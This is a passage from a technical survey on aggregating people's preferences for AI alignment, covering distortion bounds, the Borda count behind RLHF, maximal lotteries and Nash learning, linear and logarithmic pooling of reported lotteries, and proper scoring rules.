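Rules that output a lottery do better because they spread probability across options that the rankings can't separate. One such rule picks an option uniformly at random half the time. The other half, it picks each option with probability proportional to its score, where each person gives 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third, and so on. The rule's distortion is around √m, up to a logarithmic factor, and no rule based on rankings can do better than the order of √m.

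Collecting a few numbers along with the rankings also helps. Anshelevich and colleagues report that asking each person for the value of one option reduces the best guarantee for a single choice from the order of m² to the order of m. If each person answers on the order of log² m questions, the guarantee no longer depends on m.

These are worst cases, and choosing a rule by them can lead to strange results. Among rules that always pick a single option, plurality has the best possible guarantee, although few social choice theorists recommend it. Researchers often get smaller numbers by treating people and options as points in space, with each person preferring nearby options. There is then a rule whose distortion is never more than 3. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) object in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this assumes too much about preferences. If one person likes both x and y, and another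 likes x, the distances imply that the second person also likes y fairly well.

### Why preference learning computes a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result behind the earlier observation that RLHF ranks responses by Borda count. They study hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include a rater's identity, income or passing mood, and the instructions they received.

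The reasoning is short. A developer fits the reward model by choosing scores r that make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. If all pairs are equally common in the data, then at the best fit each option's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate:

Σ P(a beats b) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Both sums run over all options b, and an option counts as beating itself half the time. The right side depends on a only through r(a) and increases with it. So an option with a higher average win rate, which is its Borda count, must have a higher score.

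Siththaranjan and colleagues also show how the Borda count differs from averaging utilities. It replaces each person's utility for an option with its percentile among that person's utilities for all options. If most responses are mediocre and a few are excellent or terrible, percentiles shrink the gap between those few and the rest. That hurts the low-income students. In other cases it could be a safeguard, since the researchers think catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

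If people's utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response, the learned scores usually rank the responses by average utility despite hidden context. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because students disagree far more about how useful the information is than about how good a response is without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited error-free comparisons.

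A developer can still look for signs of hidden context. The paper's method learns a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. It was tested on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. Differences between responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the method was trained on the two parts separately, but only 53% when it was trained on both together without labels. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model respond harmfully, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A version of the method that judged each response by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, with only slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness (66% instead of 68%). Judging responses this way suits a conflict between helpfulness and harm, but it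 would not help much with the Pell Grant, where the low-income students are badly off if the assistant says too little.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another response to the Borda result is to use a different voting rule. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) object that Borda can overrule a majority. In their example, two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so Borda picks red, although three of the five people like blue best. If green, which nobody ranks first, were removed, blue would win.

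They propose maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. Let M(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(a) · q(b) · M(a, b) ≥ 0

In other words, if someone draws one option from p and one from q and asks a random person to choose, the option from p wins at least as often as it loses. If one option beats every other by majority, as blue does in the example and Refer does in the medical case, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1.

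The lottery matters when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose Answer beats Refer by 20 percentage points, Refer beats Refuse by 40, and Refuse beats Answer by 60. Every option then loses to another. The maximal lottery gives Answer 1/3, Refer 1/2 and Refuse 1/6. Against Answer, for example, the lottery loses by 20 points when it picks Refer, half the time, and wins by 60 when it picks Refuse, a sixth of the time, so its average margin is zero. Refer gets the most probability because it beats Refuse, which beats Answer by the largest margin.

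A maximal lottery always exists, and a computer can find one efficiently. If the same lottery is maximal for two groups separately, it is also maximal for the groups combined. According to *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), choosing maximal lotteries is the only rule that outputs lotteries and satisfies a particular pair of consistency axioms.

Language models have too many possible responses to list in a table of majorities. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains a policy to win comparisons against an opponent policy. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this procedure approximates a maximal lottery, and that the two are equivalent if there is no penalty for moving away from the model's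 earlier policy.

The main objection to maximal lotteries is that they count people and ignore how much each person gains. When students answer without error, the maximal lottery always leaves out the Pell Grant, even if the high-income majority is only 51%. A small change in who takes part can therefore reverse the outcome entirely. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) addresses this sensitivity with a version that optimizes for the worst case over a range of plausible populations. This makes the result more stable but adds no information about the size of people's gains.

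### How errors reveal intensity

People make mistakes when they compare responses, and these mistakes can restore some of the information that rankings leave out. People choose almost at random when they are nearly indifferent and more consistently when they have a lot at stake.

Gölz and colleagues build on this with a model in which each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times the utility of a response as its score. This is the softmax rule for two options, with sharpness β. They suggest β = 4.6 as an illustration. At that value, a user picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time.

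At that sharpness, the high-income students choose to leave out the grant only 56% of the time, because the difference is 0.05. The low-income students choose to mention it 98% of the time. Overall, mentioning the grant wins 55% of comparisons, compared with the 20% it would win if nobody made mistakes. Borda and the maximal lottery would now both select mentioning it.

Errors do not fully solve the problem, because their frequency is not proportional to the difference in utility between responses. Raising the difference from 0 to 0.1 changes the choice probabilities much more than raising it from 0.9 to 1. Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a case where every method fails. With β = 4.6, suppose 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while 81% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every response then wins about half of its comparisons with any other, so all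 responses look equally good in the data. But the special response has an average utility of 0.19, while the others have 0.08.

From cases like this, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses. At β = 4.6 this is 2.34. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. Its policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility, and a win rate of one half limits how far ahead in utility the other policy can be. RLHF has a worse guarantee even without a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy:

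| Information | Rule | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rankings of m options, utilities adding up to 1 | Plurality | Order of m² |
| Exact rankings of m options, utilities adding up to 1 | Borda | No limit |
| Exact rankings of m options, utilities adding up to 1 | Best rule that outputs a lottery | Order of √m |
| Comparisons with errors, β = 4.6 | Borda, or RLHF without a KL limit | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 |
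| Comparisons with errors, β = 4.6 | Maximal lottery, or Nash learning | 2.34 |

Gölz and colleagues model the penalty for moving away from the earlier policy as a cap on the KL divergence from it, and compare each method with the best policy under the same cap. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because the cap also applies to the opponent it trains against. The distortion of RLHF, however, can grow exponentially with β.

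One example has three responses, a, b and c. A large majority likes c best, values a slightly and b not at all. A tiny minority values only b. Almost all the comparisons in the data involve c, and b beats c slightly more often than a does, because the minority reliably chooses b over c. The reward model therefore scores b above a. This does no harm if the policy can produce c. But if the earlier policy almost never produced c, the cap stops training from raising its probability much. That leaves a and b, and RLHF puts nearly all the probability on b, which only the tiny minority values.

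This failure requires comparison data that look very different from what the earlier policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the earlier policy. Their guarantee for Nash learning depends on people making errors of the assumed kind, and its bound rises without limit as β grows and people make fewer mistakes.

Knowing who is answering can partly make up for not knowing how much they care. If the assistant knew which students had low incomes, it could mention the grant only to them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop a method that gives different lotteries to users in different groups. It matches Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap.

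They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into one error-free comparison, trained on the comparisons, and measured the results against the ratings of people left out of the training. They grouped people by age, coffee expertise, gender, whether they had children and whether they worked from home, and added one group containing everyone. For the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Giving every coffee the same probability, which ignores everyone's preferences, resulted in 1.12, so it also served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did. But all these distortions are far smaller than the theoretical worst cases, and the theory gives no guarantees for error-free comparisons.

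### Trade-offs between questions

Rankings can lose important information even when there is only one person to satisfy. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a developer choosing between two models, one that gives a better answer to a medical question and one that gives a better answer to a question about style. A developer who cares more about medicine and a developer who cares more about style would make the same comparison on each question but want different models. No training method that uses only these comparisons can give each developer the model they want.

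Whitfill and Slocum doubt that errors in people's rankings could show how strongly they prefer one response to another. People almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and they almost always prefer accurate health information to dangerous misinformation. The Bradley–Terry formula would therefore treat the two improvements as equally large.

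They therefore asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. They then trained models with direct preference optimization on either the amounts or the bare comparisons. In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which whole model they preferred. Training on amounts favoured the right model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on comparisons. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In those, training on amounts was right 92% of the time and training on comparisons 33%. (Both could be right if the rater was indifferent.)

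The effect was smaller in a full chatbot trained on the raters' judgments. Training on amounts produced the preferred response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for training on comparisons. When each case was weighted by what raters would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on amounts did worse on style, as one would expect if it shifts effort to more important cases. On Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of the time and the model trained on comparisons won 3.8%. That is a large relative gain, but both models lost nearly every time.

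In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove a similar result by treating questions as voters. They picture a language model as a set of m strategies and training as learning which strategy to use for which question. The model can't identify the ideal strategy for every question, so it needs strategies that do well on many questions. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, every training method has a loss on the order of √m for some goals.

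In the main example, the best strategy is a compromise. On two of three questions, strategy A scores 1, C scores 0.9 and B scores 0. On the third, B scores 1, C scores 0.5 and A scores 0. C has the highest total, 2.3 against 2 for A and 1 for B, but it is never the best strategy for any one question. The Borda count, which uses only the rankings on each question, selects A instead.

Zhao and colleagues think this is why comparisons discourage careful reasoning. A model that stops to check its work makes fewer serious errors on hard questions but wastes the reader's time on easy ones. For 50 reasoning and mathematics questions, they paired two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that did not. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro rated the pairs and preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of them. This shows how comparisons could come to penalize backtracking, but both answers were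 always correct, so the experiment left out the cases where backtracking is valuable. The rater was also an AI, and people might react differently.

### The case for comparisons

The usual defence of rankings is that people find them easier. Anshelevich and colleagues say that ordering options is much more feasible than assigning numbers to them, and that people may not even know their own utilities. Comparisons also avoid the calibration problem that affects grades and utilities, and a designer can count them without choosing a common unit.

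The evidence for these advantages is weaker than their popularity suggests. Whitfill and Slocum's raters said that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than a bare comparison. A model trained on the amounts also predicted new amounts with 56% lower squared error than one trained on comparisons, so the amounts were not just noise. But the raters never had to pay, and people often overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical. To make raters comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their spread. This gives every rater roughly the same influence, so it would hide a real difference between someone with a lot at stake and someone with little. That matters less for learning a single developer's preferences, which is their purpose, than it would for patients and a regulator.

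Another consistency check pooled the rescaled amounts from all raters, which formed a smooth distribution with a single peak. This is weak evidence that the raters agreed, because people can disagree about every pair and their pooled amounts can still form a smooth distribution.

Developers can also ask for something in between, such as whether a response is slightly or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on such graded answers without assuming that "much better" is worth a fixed multiple of "slightly better". The models predicted the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time, which is easier to do when there are fewer grades.

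In an experiment on image generators in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), training with the full scores of several candidate images gave better results on all five measures than training with only the identity of the best image. But those scores came from a reward model, and scores that look precise are not always informative. *GOPO* (2026) questions whether training should rely on the size of a reward model's scores at all when the reward model learned only from comparisons, and proposes using the order of the scores instead.

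### Where lotteries fit

A lottery over actions contains more information than a ranking but less than a full set of comparable utilities. Someone who reports 99/1 between two actions and someone who reports 51/49 rank them the same way. If both follow the softmax rule with the same β, the utility difference behind the 99/1 report is about 115 times as large.

Gölz and colleagues point out that a designer could recover a person's utilities, up to a constant, by observing many independent comparisons of the same pair by that person. A reported lottery provides the same information in one answer. In the Pell Grant case with β = 4.6, a high-income student would report about 44% for mentioning the grant and 56% for leaving it out, while a low-income student would report about 98% and 2%. The designer could work out from these two reports and the size of each group that the assistant should mention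 the grant.

This calculation assumes that the two groups have the same β, which the designer can't confirm from the reports. If the low-income students' β were less than a quarter of the others', the designer would wrongly conclude that the assistant should leave the grant out. Intensities inferred from lotteries are therefore comparable only within one person, and only if that person's β stays the same.

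A different kind of report would avoid the softmax calculation. Gölz and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia, in which each person's utilities add up to 1 and people vote for each option with a probability equal to their utility for it. An option's expected number of votes then equals its total utility. If principals reported lotteries in this way, a designer could average them and choose the option with the highest average. Under the softmax rule, averaging does not work in general, because probabilities do not rise in proportion to utility.

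Even for a single person, lotteries are a poor way to express large differences in importance. Suppose a clinician reports 99/1 in favour of a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one. If avoiding a dangerous dose matters ten times as much, the softmax rule requires odds of about 10²⁰ to 1. Nobody would report those odds, and the clinician might well write 99/1 both times. An amount of money or a plain rating could easily express the difference.

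## Combining several reported lotteries into one

Once every principal has reported a lottery, the designer still needs to combine them into one for the AI to follow. Statisticians have long studied the similar problem of merging several experts' probabilities into one forecast, and they usually average either the probabilities or their logarithms. Averaging probabilities divides the AI's behaviour between the principals, while averaging logarithms favours actions that no principal strongly opposes. If the principals follow the softmax rule, averaging logarithms also adds up their utilities, which brings back the problem of units in a less obvious form.

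### Two ways to average

The linear pool m is the weighted arithmetic average of the lotteries:

m(a) = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ(a)

The logarithmic pool g is their weighted geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1:

g(a) = (1/Z) · Π pᵢ(a)^wᵢ

Here pᵢ is principal i's lottery, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and Z is the number that makes g add up to 1. With equal weights, the medical assistant's principals produce these pools:

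| | Answer | Refer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Clinicians | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Regulator | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Linear pool | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

For Refer, the arithmetic average of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 is 0.40, and the geometric average is 0.378. The geometric averages for Answer and Refuse are 0.262 and 0.182, so the three geometric averages add up to 0.822. Dividing 0.378 by 0.822 gives Refer a normalized probability of 0.46.

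Each pool is the lottery closest to all the reports, if closeness means a low weighted sum of KL divergences. The pools differ because KL divergence has a direction. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, review both derivations. If the designer measures the divergence of each report from a candidate lottery q, the sum is

Σ wᵢ · KL(pᵢ ‖ q) = KL(m ‖ q) + constant

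because q enters the sum only through log q(a), and the total weight on log q(a) is m(a). The constant does not depend on q, so the sum is lowest when q is the linear pool. In the other direction, the sum is

Σ wᵢ · KL(q ‖ pᵢ) = KL(q ‖ g) − log Z

because the weighted sum of log pᵢ(a) equals log g(a) + log Z. This sum is lowest when q is the logarithmic pool.

The first sum becomes large if q leaves out an action that some principal wants, and the second becomes large if q includes an action that some principal almost rules out.

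### Vetoes, agreement and updating

A zero from one person rules out an action under the logarithmic pool, but not under the linear pool. Suppose the regulator rules out Answer and reports 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The logarithmic pool then never answers, because a geometric average that includes a zero is zero, while the linear pool still answers 30% of the time. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the logarithmic pool as seeking consensus and the linear pool as seeking coverage.

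A veto may suit a regulator with legal authority, but the logarithmic pool gives every principal a veto, even one who merely rounds a small probability down to zero. If each of the three actions gets zero probability from at least one principal, the logarithmic pool does not exist. Requiring positive probabilities only partly solves the problem. If the regulator reports 0.001 for Answer and 0.399 for Refer, the pooled probability of Answer falls from 32% to 9%, so principals have a reason to exaggerate.

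If all the principals give a set of actions the same total probability, the linear pool gives it that probability too. The logarithmic pool may not. Suppose two principals both want the assistant to refuse 10% of questions. One reports 0.89 for Answer and 0.01 for Refer, and the other reports the reverse. Under the linear pool the assistant refuses 10% of the time, as both want, but under the logarithmic pool it refuses 35% of the time. This happens because each principal nearly rules out the other's favourite, so the logarithmic pool shifts probability from Answer and Refer to Refuse, the action they agree on.

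In the linear pool, an event's probability depends only on the probabilities the principals gave to that event. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), when there are more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that has this property and also returns the principals' own lottery when they all report the same one.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues that the property is a defect. In its example, a man asks two professors how likely Richard Nixon is to live in New Jersey, and how likely he is to be an extraterrestrial. A professor who takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously is probably unreliable about where Nixon lives, but a linear pool with fixed weights ignores this. The objection is good for forecasts but has less force for wishes, because a principal's strange wish about one action does not discredit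 its wishes about the others.

A different advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether the designer removes an unavailable action before or after pooling. Suppose the answering feature breaks down. With the linear pool, the assistant refers 60% of the time if the designer removes Answer and rescales after pooling, but 65% of the time if the designer does so in each report before pooling. The logarithmic pool gives 68% in either order because, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains, removing options does not change the ratios between the others. The order also doesn't matter for any new evidence that multiplies all the experts' probabilities by the same factors, a property called external Bayesianity.

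Koliander and colleagues report that no rule has both advantages unless it copies one principal's lottery. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a reply from the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek, who thought this mattered little because a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief and need not behave like one. For an AI's principals, preserving agreement about events seems more valuable, because refusing 35% of questions when everyone asked for 10% is hard to defend, whereas a designer who keeps the original reports can always remove an action before pooling.

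### Sharpness as a hidden weight

Suppose all the principals follow the softmax rule with the same β. Each pᵢ(a) is then proportional to exp(β · uᵢ(a)), and multiplying the lotteries adds up the exponents:

Π pᵢ(a)^wᵢ ∝ exp( β · Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(a) )

The logarithmic pool is therefore the softmax of the principals' weighted average utility. In the medical case, the average utilities of Answer, Refer and Refuse are 0.53, 0.73 and 0.33. With β = 1.8, softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.32, 0.46 and 0.22, the same lottery as before. The designer can thus maximize a version of Harsanyi's weighted sum without asking the principals for their utilities.

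The identity also applies to trained language models. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) considers developers who train the same starting model on different rewards with the same KL penalty. The logarithmic pool of their models is the model they would have obtained by training on the average reward. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related equivalence for raters who report probabilities over answers.

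If the principals have different βs, the exponent becomes Σ wᵢ · βᵢ · uᵢ(a), so a principal's effective weight is wᵢ · βᵢ, and the designer still can't see βᵢ. Suppose the patients' β triples to 5.4 while their utilities stay the same. Their lottery becomes about 0.89, 0.10 and 0.00, and the logarithmic pool becomes 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10. Answer is now more likely than Refer, just as it was when the designer tripled the patients' utilities.

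This problem doesn't appear in the original example because every principal gives its favourite action six times the probability of its least favourite. Using the same ratio for everyone amounts to the convention of scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1. A designer could require the same ratio in every report, but this would be as arbitrary as choosing a unit of utility.

Sharpness also affects the linear pool. With the patients' β tripled, the AI answers 43% of the time under the linear pool. That figure can't exceed 47%, however sharp the patients' lottery becomes, because the patients control only a third of the probability. Under the logarithmic pool, it approaches 100% as their lottery sharpens.

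The effect is easy to see with a continuous choice, such as the temperature of a shared room. Suppose one person reports a bell curve around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and another reports one around 24 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. The linear pool has an average of 22 degrees and a peak near each person's favourite. The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 20.8 degrees, because it weights each person's average by one over the variance of their curve. This weighting makes sense for forecasts if the better-informed expert has the narrower curve, but accepting a narrower range of temperatures does not entitle someone to more influence over the temperature.

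### Taking turns or meeting in the middle

The linear pool is a form of time-sharing. The AI can implement it by picking a principal at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then drawing an action from that principal's lottery. Over many questions, each principal controls a share of the AI's actions roughly equal to their weight.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) compares how linear and logarithmic pools affect their members. It treats the logarithm of an agent's probability for an outcome as the agent's utility, and counts an agent as better off if the pool gives it more expected utility than its own lottery would. If the lotteries differ, the linear pool always makes the agent with the most concentrated lottery worse off. The logarithmic pool can make everyone better off if there are at least three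 outcomes, but not if there are only two.

For example, suppose one principal reports 0.299, 0.7 and 0.001 for Answer, Refer and Refuse, and another reports the same numbers in reverse order. The logarithmic pool refers 95% of the time, which raises each principal's expected utility from −0.62 under their own lottery to −0.53. Always referring would raise it further, to −0.36. Both principals gain because the pool puts more probability on Refer, which they both favour, so improving on their own lotteries is a weak test of the pool.

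The logarithmic pool is a good compromise when the principals have an acceptable second choice in common. If one principal reports probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for three actions and another reports the reverse, the logarithmic pool picks their shared second choice, referral, 78% of the time, and the linear pool picks it only 49% of the time. The linear pool is better if taking turns makes sense, such as when dividing patients between two equally good clinics, or if no single principal should be able to block an action. It is also safer if the designer doubts that sharper reports express stronger wishes.

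Neither pool is ideal if the spread in the reports is only noise. With the original utilities, each principal would get these expected utilities:

| | Patients | Clinicians | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Always refer | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

All three principals would rather the assistant always refer than follow either pool. A designer who is confident that the principals share the same β can still use the logarithmic pool to find this action, because the pool's most probable action has the highest average utility. If the principals value the spread itself, as in the first derivation of softmax, the logarithmic pool is itself the best lottery, because it maximizes the average of their objectives.

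### Pooling plans instead of steps

When an AI takes several actions in a row, pooling each step separately can produce plans that nobody wants. Suppose one principal wants the AI to go left twice, and another wants it to go right twice. If the AI picks one of them at random at each step, with equal chances, half of its plans will combine a left with a right, which neither principal wants. Picking one principal at random at the start and following that principal's whole plan avoids this.

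An AI can also pool whole plans while choosing one step at a time. After each step, it multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave that step, then rescales the weights. Once the AI has gone left, the principal who wanted to go right has a weight of zero, so the AI goes left again.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) proves a general version of this for text. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model can produce any lottery over complete texts by choosing each token with its conditional probability under that lottery, given the text so far.

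Pooling whole plans logarithmically can still produce mixed plans. Suppose each of two principals gives its preferred direction a 90% chance at each step, independently. One gives a probability of 0.81 to left-left, 0.09 to each mixed plan and 0.01 to right-right, and the other swaps the probabilities of left-left and right-right. The geometric average is 0.09 for all four plans, so mixed plans get half of the pooled probability, compared with 18% when the AI draws one principal at the start. The logarithmic pool avoids mixed plans only if the principals report very low probabilities for them, which they can't do by describing each step separately.

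Dütting and colleagues ran into this failure in practice while studying auctions in which advertisers bid for influence over a text. They prompted Google's Bard model to advertise the fictitious Gamma Hotel, prompted it separately to advertise the fictitious Beta Resort, and pooled the resulting probabilities token by token. With nearly equal weights, the linear pool produced advertisements for a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", which neither prompt had asked for. After "Gamma", the version advertising the Beta Resort still had about half the influence over the next token. If the weights had changed after each token, it would have had almost none.

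The logarithmic pool's texts did not mix up the names, but the paper shows only one text for each setting. Mixing tokens also helped when the products were compatible. For an airline and a resort, both pools produced joint advertisements at some weights, although the prompts encouraged this. A method that draws one model at the start to write the whole text would produce a joint advertisement only if that model wrote one by itself.

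Token-by-token logarithmic pooling has a less obvious problem. To pool complete texts exactly, the probability of the next token a after text s must be proportional to

Π pᵢ(a | s)^wᵢ · V(s, a)

where V(s, a) measures how far the models agree about what comes afterwards. It is 1 if they agree completely and lower if they disagree. Token-by-token pooling leaves out V, so it can choose an opening that every model likes even if they have no good continuation in common.

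Chan and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-2, an early language model, by combining the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Pooling complete texts favoured answers such as "Carl Sagan", while pooling tokens gave too much probability to answers such as "a great guy". The correlation with probabilities from a prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author was 0.96 for complete texts and 0.09 for tokens. Blair and Larson similarly warn that choosing one token at a time can produce vague statements, because a noncommittal word is often the easiest to agree on.

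Computing V exactly would require summing over all possible continuations. Chan and colleagues approximate it by generating several drafts in parallel, and regularly dropping those to which the models jointly assign low probability while copying the better ones. On most tasks they tested, including mathematics problems and database queries, pools that favor consensus did better than the best single model. A linear pool can't beat its best member on average, because its expected accuracy is the weighted average of its members' accuracies. But these tasks have correct answers, and an answer that two models agree on is more likely to be correct. The benefit may not carry over to patients and a regulator, since an action they agree on may only be the one that neither minds.

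Ignoring V sometimes does little harm. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained separate models to be helpful, harmless and humorous, and pooled them logarithmically token by token. With equal weights, the pool scored 12.8% higher overall than a model made by averaging the three models' parameters. When the aim was to balance harmlessness and humour, the pool did worse than a model retrained on the combined rewards, though retraining takes more compute. All three models came from the same starting model, so they may have agreed more about continuations than models of opposed principals would.

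### Pooling models of groups of people

Recent work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect a range of human views, often uses linear pools. The designers usually average language models' predictions of how different groups would answer a question, instead of asking people for lotteries.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a country's population into groups by age, gender and, where relevant, education, religion or ethnicity. For each group, a language model writes several points of view and estimates how someone with each view would answer a survey question. The method averages these estimates within each group and then across groups. The researchers compared the results with real survey answers from 131 countries, using a symmetric measure related to the KL divergence. The distance from the real answers was 8% to 26% lower than for Modular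 Pluralism, a 2024 method that averages the predictions of models trained on text from different communities.

Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population. With one of the four models tested, the distance was 0.276 with equal weights and 0.284 with population weights. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the predictions were less accurate for larger groups. Equal weights may improve a forecast, but they are not necessarily fairer, since they give a member of a small group more influence than a member of a large one.

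*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that Modular Pluralism assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Methods that replace communities with invented personas, as *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) does for health questions, have the same problem. Blair and Larson checked a similar assumption with 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements on the topic. They prompted a model with each person's opinion and measured the probability it assigned to each statement. These probabilities correlated only weakly with the person's ratings, though the correlation rose as the model received more of the person's text.

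Even an accurate linear pool may not give individual users a balanced answer. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that a system can match a population's range of views across many conversations while each user sees only one of those conversations. If the medical assistant follows the linear pool, about 27% of patients who ask about their dose get a refusal, and the answers and referrals other patients get don't help them.

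## Scoring rules and menus that reward truthful lotteries

Linear and logarithmic pools use the reported lotteries as given, so a principal can usually get more of what it wants by exaggerating. Economists and computer scientists have developed two ways to reward honest reports. A proper scoring rule rewards a reported probability distribution, and the reward is highest on average when the report matches what the reporter believes. With a menu, the principal chooses from a set of lotteries and the AI carries out the chosen one. Scoring rules are hard to apply to wishes because they need a later event to compare with the report, and a wish has no such event. Menus avoid this problem, but the lottery a principal picks is the principal's utility function in another form.

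### The quadratic score

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a patient will choose Answer, Refer or Refuse with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The simplest scheme pays the forecaster the probability they reported for the option the patient chooses. An honest report would earn 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 on average, but reporting that Answer is certain would earn 0.6 on average, so this scheme rewards overconfidence.

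A designer can build a better payment from a convex function, whose graph curves upwards and never falls below its tangents. Take G(p) = Σ p(a)². The tangent to G at the report r, measured at the true belief p, has the height

Σ r(a)² + Σ 2 · r(a) · (p(a) − r(a)) = Σ p(a) · [ 2 · r(a) − Σ r(b)² ]

The right side is the average, under the belief p, of a payment of

S(r, a) = 2 · r(a) − Σ r(b)²

when a happens. This payment is the quadratic scoring rule, also called the Brier score. The tangent touches G only at r, so an honest forecaster earns G(p) on average, and any other report earns less. The shortfall is

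Σ (p(a) − r(a))²

In the example, honesty still earns 0.46, but reporting that Answer is certain now earns only 0.20.

*Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences* (2015) derives the quadratic rule from the same convex function. Other convex functions give other proper rules, and apart from technical exceptions, every proper rule comes from a convex function. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces this result to papers by John McCarthy (1956) and Leonard Savage (1971). For example, the function Σ p(a) · log p(a) gives the logarithmic rule, whose score is log r(a), so a forecaster who reports zero probability for something that then happens scores minus infinity. The rule's shortfall is KL(p ‖ r).

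All these rules assume that the forecaster wants the highest average payment. A forecaster who dislikes risk might distort the report to make the payment steadier. If the payments are bounded, the designer can avoid this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money.

### Events to score a wish against

The patients want the assistant to answer 60% of dose questions, and no later event could prove that wish right or wrong. To use a scoring rule, the designer has to replace the wish with a forecast of something observable.

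One option is to score the report against the principal's own later choice. A patient could report a lottery today, discuss the options with a clinician next week, and be scored on what they then choose. This works only if the later choice reflects what the patient wants and the patient ignores the score when choosing. But the patient controls the choice and can use it to raise the score. Someone who honestly reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 expects a score of 0.46, while someone who reports that Answer is certain and then chooses it regardless of the discussion gets a score of 1. A large enough payment based on the score would therefore encourage patients to stick with the option they reported, whatever they learned from the clinician.

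*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example of a forecast that changes its own outcome. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. Predicting 90% triggers the care and makes the prediction badly wrong. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, which doesn't trigger the care. The risk then stays at 90%, fairly close to the prediction, and the patients go without care that would save most of them.

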